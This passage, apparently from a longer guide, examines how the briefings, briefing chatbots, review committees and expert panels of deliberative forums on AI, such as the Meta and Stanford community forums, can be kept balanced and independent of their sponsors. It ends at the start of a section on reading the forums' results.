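Translation can introduce ambiguity that the drafter avoided. In German, for example, a natural translation of "as humanlike as possible" would be "so menschlich wie möglich", but "menschlich" can also mean humane or kind, qualities few people would oppose in a chatbot. The Spanish and Portuguese word "humano" has the same double meaning. A careful translator could use a phrase closer to "as similar to a human being as possible", although it sounds clumsier. The organisers can also ask a second translator who has not seen the English text to translate the German version back, but this works poorly for words with two meanings because the second translator may well render "menschlich" as "human". Asking a few German speakers what they think the proposal would allow is a better test.

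Video reaches people who never opened the information pack. For Taiwan's 2024 deliberation on AI and information integrity, the organisers made two videos of about four and a half minutes each and played them before the group discussions, according to Participedia, a public database of participation projects. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists four topics for that event, so each topic could get a little over two minutes, which leaves room for only a sentence or two on each side of a policy choice. Participants could also look up information on the platform during the discussions.

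A video can also be lopsided even if its script is balanced. Suppose the narrator reads the case for AI glasses over pictures of a blind woman crossing a street with their help, and the case against over a grey screen with text. A reviewer who read only the script would miss the imbalance. Music and the narrator's tone of voice can also favor one side. Reviewers therefore need to watch the finished video in each language, early enough for the producers to change it.

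### A chatbot that knows only the briefing

Before the wearables forum, participants could ask questions of the Stanford lab's chatbot, which answered only from the briefing. About 180 people, more than half of the US sample, did so.

A chatbot helps people who would not finish a long document. A participant who has never heard of frontier AI can ask what it means, and then ask for an example, without her group knowing she needed help. She can also go straight to the subject she cares about. Someone with poor eyesight or limited schooling may find a short answer easier than a page of text. These advantages matter if a briefing is supposed to give everyone the same basic knowledge.

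A committee can approve every sentence of a briefing, but it can't approve every chatbot answer in advance, because most of these chatbots use a language model that composes each answer anew. The model may summarise a pro in strong words and a con in weak ones, or add something from its training that isn't in the briefing. Participants will probably still trust the chatbot because the organisers gave it to them.

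An accurate answer can also mislead. If one participant asks how AI glasses help people with disabilities and another asks how they threaten privacy, a chatbot that answers only those questions will give the first person only pros and the second only cons. Both answers may match the briefing word for word, but participants reading it on paper would probably have seen the opposing argument a few lines away. The organisers could have the chatbot add the main reply to any argument it gives, which would apply Fishkin's criterion to each answer. Some users would find the extra sentence tiresome, but it is short enough to be worth including.

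A chatbot therefore needs a test of its behaviour. Before the event, supporters and opponents of each proposal could each write twenty questions, including leading ones such as "Why are these glasses so dangerous?" The organisers would put every question to the chatbot several times, since its answers may vary. They would also repeat the test in every language of the forum, because a team that tested only the English version could easily miss a fault in the Hindi one. People from both sides would then mark claims that have no basis in the briefing, missing replies, and refusals.

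If the briefing doesn't mention what happens when a bystander asks the wearer to delete a recording, the chatbot will refuse to answer a participant who asks about it, and she may conclude that her question was foolish. But the organisers can use a log of refused questions to find out what people wanted to know and the drafters left out. Because participants used the chatbot before the event, the organisers could read the log in time to pass the most common questions to the expert panel. They would have to tell participants that someone will read what they type, and remove names from the log before reading it.

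### Drafting briefings with language models

A language model could also write the briefing. Researchers who study citizens' assemblies have begun to examine how AI could be used in them, and preparing information for members is an obvious use. Konya and colleagues' method, in which GPT-4 drafts policy clauses from public dialogues, could be adapted for this. A few hundred people would write down why they support or oppose a proposal, a model would group their reasons, and the drafter would choose the pros and cons from those groups. The arguments would then come from the public rather than the sponsor's staff, though a consideration that few people had thought of could still be left out.

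AI models can do tasks that small teams rarely have time for. A drafter could ask a model for the strongest objections that a teacher, a blind user or a bystander might raise to her draft. She could also ask it to write a version for readers who left school early, or to list every adjective in the background that favours one side. Some of its suggestions will be useless, but she can discard those quickly.

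Using a language model to write the arguments themselves is riskier. Models easily produce equal numbers of pros and cons, at equal length and in the same polite tone. Equal number and equal length are the two weakest tests of balance, but a text that passes them looks fair at a glance, so reviewers may read it less closely. A model's knowledge of AI products may also be out of date, and it can cite studies that don't exist.

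The maker of a model used to draft a briefing can also have a conflict of interest. Suppose a company that sells chatbots sponsors a forum on how humanlike they should be and uses its own model to draft the briefing. The company's staff have already decided how warm and humanlike that model should sound, and they trained it accordingly. They may not have meant to influence the forum, but participants would be right to complain if they learned afterwards that the company's model had drafted the briefing. Using another company's model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because most developers of large models also sell chatbots.

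Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-enabled deliberation in ways that serve democratic ends. This matters for drafting, because a ministry that uses a model because it has no time to write a briefing may not have time to check one properly either. A model saves the most work on tasks where mistakes are easy to spot, such as finding loaded words in an existing draft.

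For the arguments, the organisers can ask an opponent and a supporter of humanlike chatbots to write a hundred words each, since each knows which of their own side's arguments persuaded them and which they find embarrassing. Each can then read and answer the other's text, and the organisers can use a model to check the result for jargon and omissions. If they publish the model's suggestions with the final briefing, readers can see which ones the editors accepted.

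## Having the briefing checked: committees, independence and disclosure

People who write a briefing rarely notice when they have left out an argument they didn't think of, so in Meta's forums an outside advisory committee checks the briefing before participants get it. Meta reported in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that opinions in the 2023 chatbot forum changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions, and took this as a sign that participants understood the proposals better. A slanted briefing could have produced the same change. To judge which explanation is more likely, an outsider needs to know who checked the briefing and what they could do about a passage they thought unfair.

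### What a committee can do

Chang and colleagues describe the 2023 committee in a single sentence, as a "distinguished" group that vetted the briefing materials. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes the 2025 wearables committee in almost the same words. Neither description covers who appointed the members, how long they had, or what happened when they objected to something.

Without those details, "vetted" could mean a quick read or months of argument. The most important detail is probably who appoints the reviewers. A sponsor will tend to pick people it already knows, who have usually found a way to work with it. It's better if the lab picks them, although the lab may hope to run the sponsor's next forum. Organisers could instead ask a few groups that have criticised the product to nominate one member each.

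Reviewers also need to see everything that participants will see. A reviewer who gets only the English text can't catch a loaded word in the Hindi version, and one who first sees the draft after the proposals are final can't add a proposal. It is unclear whether the "briefing materials" that the two committees vetted included the videos and, in 2025, the chatbot.

It also matters whether reviewers can block a text or only comment on it. Suppose a briefing covers a proposal to let AI agents buy things for users without asking each time, and a reviewer points out that it never mentions who bears the loss when an agent orders the wrong thing. If she can only comment, the drafter may reply that there is no room, and participants will never learn that anyone raised the problem. If she has a veto, the drafter has to add the argument or drop the proposal.

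Giving every committee member a veto also has drawbacks. A member who likes the product can veto the strongest argument against it, and a text that everyone on a mixed committee accepts may be blander than what either side would have written. A reasonable compromise is to let the drafter decide but require her to print any objection she rejects, in a sentence or two of the reviewer's own words. Participants who care about refunds could then ask the expert panel about them.

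Reviewers may also disagree with each other. If they dispute a fact, such as how often AI agents make mistakes, the briefing can give both figures and their sources. If they dispute whether an argument is good, the briefing should usually keep it, since the participants are there to judge the arguments.

Meta has given much stronger guarantees to another outside body, its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about removing posts and banning users. According to Democracy Technologies, an irrevocable trust that Meta pays into funds the board, and Meta has pledged to carry out the board's decisions unless that would break the law. Meta can also ask the board for recommendations, which it doesn't have to follow. In 2023, it did not follow the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia.

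The same idea would work on a small scale, without a trust fund, for a committee that checks 50 pages. If reviewers receive a fee, the university could hold the money and fix the amount before anyone sees a draft, so that a reviewer who raises objections is paid the same as the others.

### Who checked which briefing

Chang and colleagues name neither the committee's members nor the experts in their description of the 2023 forum's design, and their table of contents lists no annex of names. Other accounts of the forum don't name them either. Stanford CDDRL's announcement of the results mentions "panels of competing experts", and Democracy Technologies gives only the number of experts, six. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that worked on the forum, reports that participants credited the quality of the experts for their good experience. Participants presumably saw the experts'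 names on their screens, but readers of the report can't look up what any of the experts had previously said about chatbots.

The lab's public pages on the 2024 forum on agents don't name anyone who reviewed the briefing either. The page that introduces the report, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), explains only the questions and the samples, including a control group of 1,033 people. The lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* lists several changes that Meta and the lab made after hearing from stakeholders. Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the results. The lab planned calls with past participants, going back to 2022, to tell them about the findings and Meta's response. Meta also supported a group of independent researchers to evaluate the forums' data and publish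 papers on it.

These changes are useful, and they address a complaint from 2023, when some participants didn't know what would happen with their opinions. But they all concern what happens after the second survey, and none lets outsiders see how the organisers prepared the briefing.

The lab disclosed more about the November 2025 industry forum on agents. Stanford CDDRL names two organisations that vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy: the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public input on AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington. It also mentions academics from Ashoka University and the "Institute of Technology-Jodhpur", presumably the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur. Some of the reviewers also served on the expert panels.

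With these names, a reader can check what the Center for Democracy and Technology has published about AI agents, or ask it whether the drafters accepted its comments. But the announcement names only institutions, not individuals, and naming a university with hundreds of academics reveals little about the views of the one who read the draft. The word "including" before the list suggests that there were other reviewers, and the announcement doesn't specify which reviewers sat on the panels. Meta's own summary of the forum lists the six companies but none of the reviewers.

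This does not necessarily show progress from anonymous committees to named ones, because the wearables forum took place in the same month, with the same lab, and its report names nobody.

| Forum | What the organisers disclosed about the reviewers | The reviewers' other roles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, October 2023 | A "distinguished Advisory Committee", no names | Provided many of the panel experts | Chang and colleagues |
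| Agents, October 2024 | No names in the release or on the report's page | Not stated | Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab |
| Agents (industry forum), November 2025 | Two organisations and academics from two Indian institutions, no individuals | Some sat on the panels, and one organisation advised the project | Stanford CDDRL |
| Wearables, November 2025 | A "distinguished advisory committee", no names | Provided many of the panel experts | Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab |

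The difference may come from the sponsors. Six companies that compete or do business with one another have more reason than a single company to show that no sponsor controlled the text. The difference may also just reflect who happened to write each page.

Organisers can have good reasons to keep reviewers' names private for a while. A reviewer whose name is public before the event may hear from lobbyists, or from strangers who dislike the project. Once the second survey is over, pressure on her can no longer change what participants read, so this reason mostly no longer applies. A reviewer who fears harassment could still ask the organisers to publish only her field and employer.

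### A reviewer that was also a partner

Because the lab named the Collective Intelligence Project, readers can check what else it did for the forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's 2025 announcement that two more companies were joining, *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*, described the group as "advised by" the Collective Intelligence Project. The organisation claimed a larger role in its own *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, where it said it had joined the lab and the six companies in convening the forum.

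The Collective Intelligence Project also surveys people around the world about AI in a series called Global Dialogues, and it developed one round in close partnership with the forum. The lab planned to use insights from the series in the forum. If any of those survey results went into the briefing, the Collective Intelligence Project was checking its own research.

None of this is evidence that the Collective Intelligence Project reviewed the briefing badly. An adviser who has followed a project for months may catch mistakes that a stranger would miss. Nor does the organisation simply repeat the industry's views. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, it argues that labs alone shouldn't decide how AI agents evolve. But a convener wants the event to go well and to happen on the announced date, so if it finds a serious fault in the briefing a week before, it has a reason to accept a small correction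 where an outsider might ask for a delay. The other reviewers could have made up for this if some of them had no part in organising the forum.

A different problem arises when reviewers also sit on the expert panel, which is the participants' best chance to hear an argument that the briefing left out. A reviewer who didn't notice during the review that the briefing ignored bystanders is unlikely to bring them up on the panel. Even if she does notice, she may be reluctant to tell an audience that the text she approved was incomplete. Some overlap is harmless and saves the organisers from explaining the subject twice, but at least a few panelists should have had no part in reviewing the briefing.

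### How a sponsor can shape a briefing without meaning to

A company that pays for a forum and helps choose its topics can influence what participants learn, even if everyone involved acts in good faith. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose, deliberative process and results of projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. A project's purpose affects its briefing because drafters choose facts and arguments to suit the event.

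The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab was open about the purpose of the industry forum. Its *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* promises that the forum will "improve product market fit" by showing companies what users want from AI agents. It also expects the forum to build trust and legitimacy with users, and to strengthen relations between companies in support of industry standards. These aims are reasonable, and a company that knows what people want may well build a better agent. But a briefing written for these aims will probably spend more time on how an agent should ask for permission than on whether people are better off without an agent.

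This can happen without anyone behaving badly. A product manager suggests the questions she is working on because answers would help her, and the drafter and reviewers then work on them honestly.

Continuing relationships can have a similar effect. The lab has worked with Meta on forums since 2022, and after the 2024 forum a team of Meta's AI experts began doing research with it on how AI could help run deliberations. BIT, which developed the educational materials for the 2023 forum, writes of an "ongoing partnership" with Meta. It had already worked with the company on forums about climate content and about harassment in the metaverse. People in this position may avoid a quarrel over one paragraph without deciding to please the client. But the lab has built its method and reputation over decades, mostly with other partners, and a scandal over a slanted briefing would damage both.

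### The replies

Defenders of the forums can point out that Stanford ran the proceedings and reported the results itself. Democracy Technologies confirms that the lab's team administered the 2023 forum, and Meta leaves it to the lab to publish the final reports. Some of the findings are unfavorable to Meta, which sells AI glasses. After the wearables forum, 39.1% of US participants agreed that such glasses would improve their ability to do what they need to do in daily life, the highest figure among four questions of this kind. A sponsor that controlled the reporting would probably have softened such results or left them out.

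This is good evidence that the lab reports what it finds, but it is less clear who was responsible for the briefing. Chang and colleagues say the Stanford lab directed the design of the 2023 forum, in collaboration with BIT and Meta. BIT says that it "designed and delivered" the forum itself, with Meta as sponsor. Both accounts could be true if BIT wrote the briefing and Stanford ran the sessions, but then Stanford's role would be no assurance that the briefing was sound. Independent reporting also can't make up for a bad briefing, because the lab would be honestly reporting what people thought after reading it.

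Aviv Ovadya, a researcher embedded as an observer in the 2022 metaverse forum, wrote in Wired that he saw no attempt to force an outcome. His testimony deserves weight because he had a better chance than most outsiders of noticing if Meta's staff had demanded particular results. But it concerns a different forum, held before the ones on AI, and a cruder charge than the one above. A company that merely asks about the things it cares about isn't forcing an outcome, so an observer who watched every session might find nothing to object to.

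The 2023 forum was also open to outsiders. The observer from Democracy Technologies had administrator access and could read full transcripts and see how long each participant had spoken. This suggests that the organisers had nothing to hide in the small groups.

Participants might notice a slant in the briefing, but they can't object to the omission of an argument they have never heard. In the wearables forum, 20% of US participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, while a majority thought it tried to make sure that the group considered opposing arguments. These answers concern the software that ran the discussions, not the briefing. Most participants also found the issue guide valuable, but that doesn't show it was balanced.

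A more practical reply is that company forums are new. Kris Rose, then head of governance insights at Meta, told Democracy Technologies that as far as he knew no company had used this model before, and the outlet concluded that experimental processes can't be expected to meet every standard of good practice. This defence was fair in 2023 but has become weaker with each new forum. It never applied to the lab, which had decades of experience with briefings. The lab put the briefing for its own October 2025 deliberation on Colorado's AI law on its website.

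Some critics would rather take companies out of the process. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly that is independent of both national governments and the labs that build the most advanced AI. Excluding governments makes sense because companies lobby heavily on AI policy, so a ministry may consult the public about a plan that companies helped to write. An independent assembly would still need a committee and disclosure, because someone has to pay for it and write its briefing, and a foundation with strong views on AI could shape the text as easily as a company could. It would also lack one advantage of a company forum, whose sponsor can change the product the next day.

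### The 2026 industry forum

The 2026 Industry-Wide Forum will be the next test of these practices. Alice Siu of the Stanford lab says it will include more companies and a wider range of questions, again on public attitudes towards AI agents. Her announcement doesn't name the new companies, the countries or the reviewers.

Having more sponsors could help or hurt the briefing. Each company has less influence over the text when ten split the cost, and a payment firm may welcome the mention of a risk that a chatbot maker would prefer to leave out. But all the sponsors want people to use agents. Each added sponsor also makes it harder to find reviewers who know the subject and have never taken money from any of them.

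The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's invitation-only symposium, scheduled for July 2026, gives some idea of its current interests. The lab describes the meeting as part of its efforts to involve the public and industry leaders in how to develop AI agents. The topics include trust, AI literacy and the "challenges and obstacles people face in adopting AI". The last phrase presents adoption as the goal and reluctance as something to overcome. The call for papers also covers perceived risks, and a symposium isn't a briefing, but reviewers of the 2026 briefing should still check for the same assumption. Someone who doesn't want an agent to handle her money may have faced no obstacle and decided against it after thinking it over.

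### What to ask for

Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* explains that the forums are based on the idea that people affected by a policy have a right to discuss it and understand the reasons for it. Readers of a forum's results can reasonably ask to discuss and understand those results too, starting with the briefing.

The final briefing text, in every language and with the videos, is the most useful thing to have. Anyone who has it can repeat the committee's review, and a blind user or a teacher may spot an omission that no committee member would have seen. Readers who have only the reviewers' names know whom they are supposed to trust but can't check the material themselves. The industry forum's announcement names reviewers but doesn't include what they reviewed. It invites readers to contact Siu for "a full briefing on the Industry-Wide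 Forum", which probably means a presentation about the forum, but asking her for the participants' text as well would take little effort.

After that, readers should ask for the reviewers' comments and the drafters' response to each, which could go in a two-column table. If a reviewer wrote that the section on shopping agents ignored people who share a bank account, and the drafter answered "no space", readers can decide whether that was a good reason. An empty table would suggest a careless review, because experts with competing views who read 50 pages on AI closely would probably find something to change. Readers also need the first draft and the last one before the committee's review, so they can tell whether the important changes came from the reviewers or the sponsor's staff, and whether an argument was removed before the committee saw it.

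The list of names should include each reviewer's employer, any money she or her organisation has received from the sponsors in, say, the past three years, and any other role she had in the forum. The entry for other roles can be brief, such as "Advised the project and sat on the panel". Readers should also ask who appointed her.

Saying that a poll was run "in collaboration with" companies doesn't disclose enough about its funding. The lab's announcements of the industry forum list the companies and quote their executives, but don't give the cost or each company's share. Readers should ask for both, and for the contract terms that concern the briefing and the report, especially any that let a sponsor demand changes to them or delay publication. If a company objects that early drafts reveal its product plans, it can black out those lines, as long as the organisers mark where they were.

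## Choosing the experts and running the question sessions

Participants will think of questions that a briefing doesn't answer, however carefully a committee checks it. They can put these questions to the expert panel. The experts answer live, so nobody can check their answers for balance beforehand. Organisers influence these sessions mainly by choosing the panel and deciding how questions reach it.

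### From a group's question to an expert's answer

The 2023 chatbot forum had well over a hundred small groups, so even one question from each would have been too many for its six panelists. At five minutes a question, a panel can answer twelve in an hour. Someone, normally the plenary's moderator, has to merge duplicates, choose which of the remaining questions to ask and put them in order. Neither Democracy Technologies's account of the 2023 forum nor the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the wearables forum explains how the organisers did this.

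Choosing only the questions that the most groups asked would probably favor points that the briefing already covers, because groups spend their time on its proposals. A question from a single group, such as whether a chatbot may advise a child about her parents' divorce, is more likely to reveal something the drafters missed. The moderator could choose most questions by popularity and draw the last few by lot. She should also vary which expert answers first, because the first answer often influences how the others respond.

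Experts can answer leftover questions in writing after the session. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, studied three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland. A citizens' jury is a small group of citizens who question witnesses and then work out joint recommendations. Each jury of 15 to 18 people heard the witnesses on one Saturday and deliberated on another, two or three weeks later. In between, the witnesses answered outstanding questions by email. A forum on AI could do the same if it left a few days between the event and the second survey.

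The interval also meant that jurors discussed the evidence after hearing it. Participants in the 2023 chatbot forum had less chance to do this, because the plenary came after the small groups on both days and each day had its own topic. Someone who heard an expert explain on Saturday how chatbots give advice spent Sunday discussing how chatbots should interact with people. Holding the plenary midway through each day's session would let groups discuss an expert's answer before rating the proposals it concerned.

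### When the briefing's reviewers sit on the panel

Panelists who also reviewed the briefing, as many did in Meta's forums, may repeat its omissions and can also make its claims look better supported than they are. For example, a briefing might state that AI agents seldom buy the wrong thing. If a sceptical participant asks the panel whether this is true and a panelist who approved the sentence says yes, the participant will think she has heard it from two sources.

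Organisers have a practical reason to use the same people twice, since experts are hard to recruit. Roberts and colleagues report that the organisers of the Scottish juries approached 25 people to find seven witnesses. One of the seven came from the project's Stewarding Board, which had drawn up the list of candidates, because the organisers could find nobody else. A Canadian project on electricity approached 34 people for seven places.

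A forum could separate the roles of reviewer and panelist without much extra work. Different people could recruit each group, and reviewers could hold at most two of the six panel seats. The other panelists could read the briefing a week before the event and each begin the first plenary by naming one thing it left out. Reviewers could still help by explaining what a passage in the briefing means. In the Scottish juries, two of the organisers did this as "information officers", who answered only from the handbook and the witnesses' presentations. Roberts and colleagues found them useful but noted that information officers could influence the deliberation.

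### Who picks the panel

Roberts and colleagues rank ways of choosing witnesses by how much say participants have, and Meta's forums did poorly by that ranking. They least favor having the commissioning body recommend the witnesses, and consider an oversight panel only slightly better. They would rather have participants set the selection method, choose from a list of willing candidates or, best of all, name the witnesses themselves.

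Participants who are new to a subject may not know which experts they need to hear, and may choose ones who agree with them. A list of candidates reduces both problems. In 2016, the 50 members of a South Australian citizens' jury on nuclear fuel picked witnesses from 85 people who had made submissions to an official inquiry. A later jury of 350 chose from 200 candidates, including 40 that the jurors had added.

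Those juries lasted several weekends, but a two-day online poll could also let participants choose some of the experts. The organisers could send participants short profiles of 20 candidates with the briefing and let them vote for two of the six panelists. The organisers would choose the other four, so that the panel couldn't be made up entirely of experts who share one popular position.

Whoever chooses the experts, those who accept may differ from those invited. All seven witnesses in the Scottish juries were men, although the organisers had invited several women. Lack of time was the main reason people gave for declining, and half of those who gave it mentioned family or caring responsibilities. In *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion*, Roberts and her co-authors argue that organisers should set targets for a diverse pool of experts and report the barriers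 that keep people away. Panelists don't have to travel to an online forum, but they still have to give up a weekend.

### Advocates, specialists and people affected

The Stanford lab calls its panelists "competing experts", which suggests advocates for opposing positions. Advocates know their own side's best arguments and have a reason to catch the other side's mistakes. But all seven witnesses in the Scottish juries found the debate format problematic, most because a complex issue has more than two sides.

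The alternative is a specialist who knows the subject but hasn't taken a side. Lightbody and Roberts (2019) say in *Experts* that such people can help participants explore trade-offs and may be more willing to admit the limits of what they know. They are also hard to find. The Scottish jurors found their "neutral" witness helpful, but they and the other witnesses doubted that he was neutral, and one complaint was that "there's nobody to cross-examine him". It would be better to introduce such an expert as undecided and let the advocates challenge her. Four advocates and two undecided specialists would suit most proposals.

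The panel also needs several kinds of knowledge. If a proposal would let chatbots remember past conversations, an engineer can explain what deletion removes, a lawyer what the law already requires, and a psychologist how people behave when they know a chatbot remembers them. A panel of only engineers would have to guess at much of this. An engineer is still necessary. After the wearables forum, only 13.4% of US participants could correctly identify what kind of data large language models (the systems behind chatbots) use, compared with 12.0% before it.

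Lightbody and Roberts use a classification from earlier work by Lansdell in which people with direct experience of an issue can also count as experts. The board of the Scottish juries chose not to invite any such people. At least half the witnesses thought local residents would have strengthened the sessions, while others considered them unqualified. One witness said that to win people over to community renewables, "I don't send someone in a suit that knows everything about wind turbines". He would send somebody who had recently known nothing about the subject and then developed a successful project.

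His remark supports inviting such people, but it also shows how an organiser could use a likeable speaker to win support for a policy. A panel on AI glasses that includes a blind woman who relies on them should therefore also include someone a stranger has filmed without permission. A specialist can then explain how common each experience is, which neither speaker can know from their own life.

### Experts who depend on AI companies

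The three Scottish witnesses who supported wind farms all worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body, and others accused them of sticking to the industry line. Some witnesses from outside universities regarded academics as "loose cannons" who did not have to answer for what they said.

This problem is harder for AI forums because fewer well-informed people are independent of the industry. Many experts on the failures of AI agents work or have worked for a developer, or depend on one for grants, computing power or early access to models. An engineer may be the only person who knows how often her company's agent exceeds a user's spending limit, and the company may not allow her to tell anyone. A professor with a company grant is freer to speak, but she may hesitate to embarrass the people who will decide on her next grant.

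Excluding everyone with such a tie would leave a panel with little inside knowledge. A reasonable compromise is to give one seat to a company employee, direct factual questions about the product to her, and have someone from outside the industry comment on each answer. An employee of a rival company would be a weak check, because the rival also wants people to use agents. Critics can have interests too. A consultant who sells protection against rogue agents benefits if participants fear them.

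Before each panelist's first answer, the moderator should state in one sentence her employer, recent funding, shares in AI companies and any agreement that restricts what she may say. Participants can then use this information as they listen. A list on a website would reach only the few who looked for it.

Many questions about AI need little knowledge of AI, so organisers can also avoid much of the problem by choosing experts from other fields. A fraud investigator knows how thieves persuade people to hand over money, and a nurse knows what a confused patient will agree to. Neither is likely to depend on an AI company for income.

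However, such people may need to be paid. None of the projects that Roberts and colleagues examined paid its witnesses a fee, and five of the seven Scottish witnesses thought payment inappropriate or unnecessary. One argued that being paid by someone compromises your position. But a company's product manager may attend as part of her job, while the nurse gives up a weekend. Paying everyone the same fee, from the university rather than the sponsor, would reduce this difference.

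### What makes an expert persuasive

Most of the Scottish witnesses thought a speaker's affiliation affected how credible the evidence seemed. They suggested trust in the witness mattered more than the evidence, and they worried that charisma would sway the jurors. One objected that industry groups could afford "slick presentations" that voluntary groups couldn't match. Yet the researchers who observed the juries saw jurors mostly trying to learn facts and clear up points they hadn't understood, and paying less attention to emotional reactions.

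This evidence comes from seven witnesses in one set of citizens' juries, and much of it concerns what they believed about other people's reactions. The interviews give organisers reasons to take precautions, but they don't show how much delivery changes opinions. Measuring that would take an experiment, and nobody had a charming speaker and a dull one present the same argument to different juries.

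Experts may also need different speaking skills in an AI forum. The Scottish witnesses each gave a talk of 10 to 15 minutes before taking questions, whereas Meta's panelists answered questions that the groups had written. Meta's format leaves less room for polished slides but favours people who think quickly and have had media training. Several Scottish witnesses said the experience was more demanding than they had expected, despite a written briefing. Practising with difficult questions would help a nurse or a shopkeeper more than a company spokesperson.

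It would also give organisers a chance to correct a panelist's attitude. At least three of the Scottish witnesses thought their job was to educate the jurors, and one remarked, "I don't think people exercise a huge amount of thought". An expert who believes this will probably lecture. Lightbody and Roberts warn against phrases such as "the science says", which discourage further questions. In a discussion of AI, "this technology is coming anyway" can have the same effect, since it implies that people's ratings make no difference.

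Lightbody and Roberts note that when experts disagree, their conflicting technical arguments can confuse participants, who then judge by emotion or lose interest. They also note that a debate can lead participants to think that the best arguer is right. Fishkin has claimed instead that once participants learn that experts disagree, they feel freer to examine the issue for themselves.

Which of these happens probably depends on whether participants find out why the experts disagree. Suppose one panelist would let AI agents pay bills and another would not. If the panelists disagree about how often agents make mistakes, participants can ask for the figures. If they agree on the figures but one thinks people should always approve their own spending, more data won't help, and participants have to decide what they value. The moderator can ask both panelists whether any figure would change their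 minds.

### Two European panels on technology

Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, describe what can happen when organisers take less care over speakers. They observed a European Commission panel on virtual worlds in 2023, with 150 citizens from across the EU, and a Belgian government panel on AI in 2024, with 60 Belgians. Participants in these panels, which were not deliberative polls, wrote recommendations or broad "visions" over three weekends.

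At the virtual worlds panel, Commission staff provided the largest share of the expert input, followed by academics, with company representatives and IT consultants close behind. The organisers explained little about the speakers' interests. They invited a director from the carmaker Renault as an expert and played a three-minute promotional video about the company's "industrial metaverse", with no critic to respond. On the third day, participants wrote questions for the experts, who answered them only at the end of the day, after the groups had done their first work on the recommendations. An improv theatre troupe gave comic answers to the same questions alongside the experts.

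The Belgian panel heard from more than 40 experts, most of them from research, consulting and business. Petit and Oleart found no trade unions and no critical experts from groups that work on data rights or labour. Participants got no initial briefing, because the organisers wanted to start from what citizens "thought or felt" about AI instead of a strict presentation. The organisers may have sincerely wanted to avoid steering them, but they also demonstrated 15 applications of AI on the first day and gave out a reading list that included books by Microsoft's president and by the head of its AI division. Without a briefing, participants probably learned much of what they were told about AI from product demonstrations.

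Petit and Oleart conclude that the panels built support for existing EU policy, which they think favours large technology companies. They call this "citizenwashing", the pretence of acting on the public's behalf. More than a quarter of the virtual worlds panel's 23 recommendations were about research, innovation, development and the labour market. Only one mentioned penalties for companies, and only one mentioned binding legislation.

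The researchers attended every session of both panels and catalogued the experts, so their account of who spoke is strong evidence. Their account of the speakers' effect is weaker because many Europeans may have wanted investment in technology anyway, and the study had no survey from before the panels and no comparison group that heard other speakers. The researchers accept that agreement between citizens and existing policy is not a problem in itself, and they say they don't reject deliberative democracy as a whole.

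Petit and Oleart's most worrying observation is that the Belgian panel's organisers changed the selection of experts for the last session. The organisers thought participants had been very critical of AI in the early sessions and wanted to "re-balance" this view. They could defend this if participants had heard only one side, but according to Petit and Oleart, none of the experts had attacked AI outright, so the organisers were correcting the citizens' opinions, not the evidence. The equivalent in a deliberative poll would be reading Saturday's transcripts and then inviting experts friendlier to AI for Sunday. Organisers can prevent this by choosing the panel before the first survey and adding experts afterwards only when participants ask for them.

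### A panel on AI agents and payments

Participants in the 2025 industry forum were cautious about letting AI agents handle financial tasks, Stanford CDDRL reports, but more open to it with safeguards such as approval before the agent completes an action. Suppose a later forum asks people to rate this invented proposal: "AI agents should be able to make payments for me without asking each time." A busy organiser might invite these six people:

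- a product manager from a sponsoring company that makes agents
- a computer scientist whose research another sponsor funds
- a fraud specialist from a payment company
- a lawyer who advises technology firms
- a researcher from a digital-rights group who also reviewed the briefing
- an economist who studies online shopping

The panel includes technical, legal, economic and civil-society experts, but four of them earn money from the industry and a fifth approved the briefing. Only the economist has neither tie. The organiser can find other gaps by listing the questions participants are likely to ask and checking who could answer each one.

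| Likely question | Who could answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Can a fake shop trick the agent into paying? | Computer scientist, fraud specialist | Someone without industry income |
| Who bears the loss if it buys the wrong thing? | Lawyer | Someone who represents customers |
| Do people read approval requests or just press "yes"? | Product manager | An outside check on her figures |
| What if my husband and I share the account? | Nobody from professional experience | Someone who sees such disputes |
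| Would it help me if I can't see the checkout page? | Nobody from personal experience | A blind shopper |

A better panel would keep the product manager, because she knows how the agent works. An independent security researcher would replace both the computer scientist and the fraud specialist, and a lawyer who represents bank customers would replace the one who advises firms. A debt adviser can talk about couples and shared accounts, and a blind shopper can talk about checkout pages. The sixth seat could go to a researcher who studies how people respond to approval requests.

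But this panel may lean the other way. The security researcher, the lawyer and the debt adviser all work on things that have gone wrong, and the only certain supporter of the proposal works for a sponsor. The organiser could give the last seat to a shop owner who wants an agent to pay her suppliers. The organiser shouldn't guess at the others' opinions, since the blind shopper may hate the idea, but she can ask all six to rate the proposal from 0 to 10 before she confirms the invitations. If five of them answer below 4, she needs to change the panel.

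The final six experts still can't say whether people read approval requests. This gap is serious because approval was one of the safeguards that made participants in 2025 more open to financial uses, and it offers little protection if people press "yes" out of habit. The organiser can ask the researcher who lost her seat to write a paragraph for the briefing and answer questions in writing. If the forum includes India, as the 2025 one did, Indian participants will also need a lawyer who knows refund rights in India.

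## Reading the before-and-after results of the AI forums

A forum's results table usually has a row for each proposal and columns for participants' average ratings before and after the event. The 2023 chatbot forum is the best one for learning to read these tables, because Chang and colleagues published the control group's ratings as well as the participants'.

### One proposal in four countries

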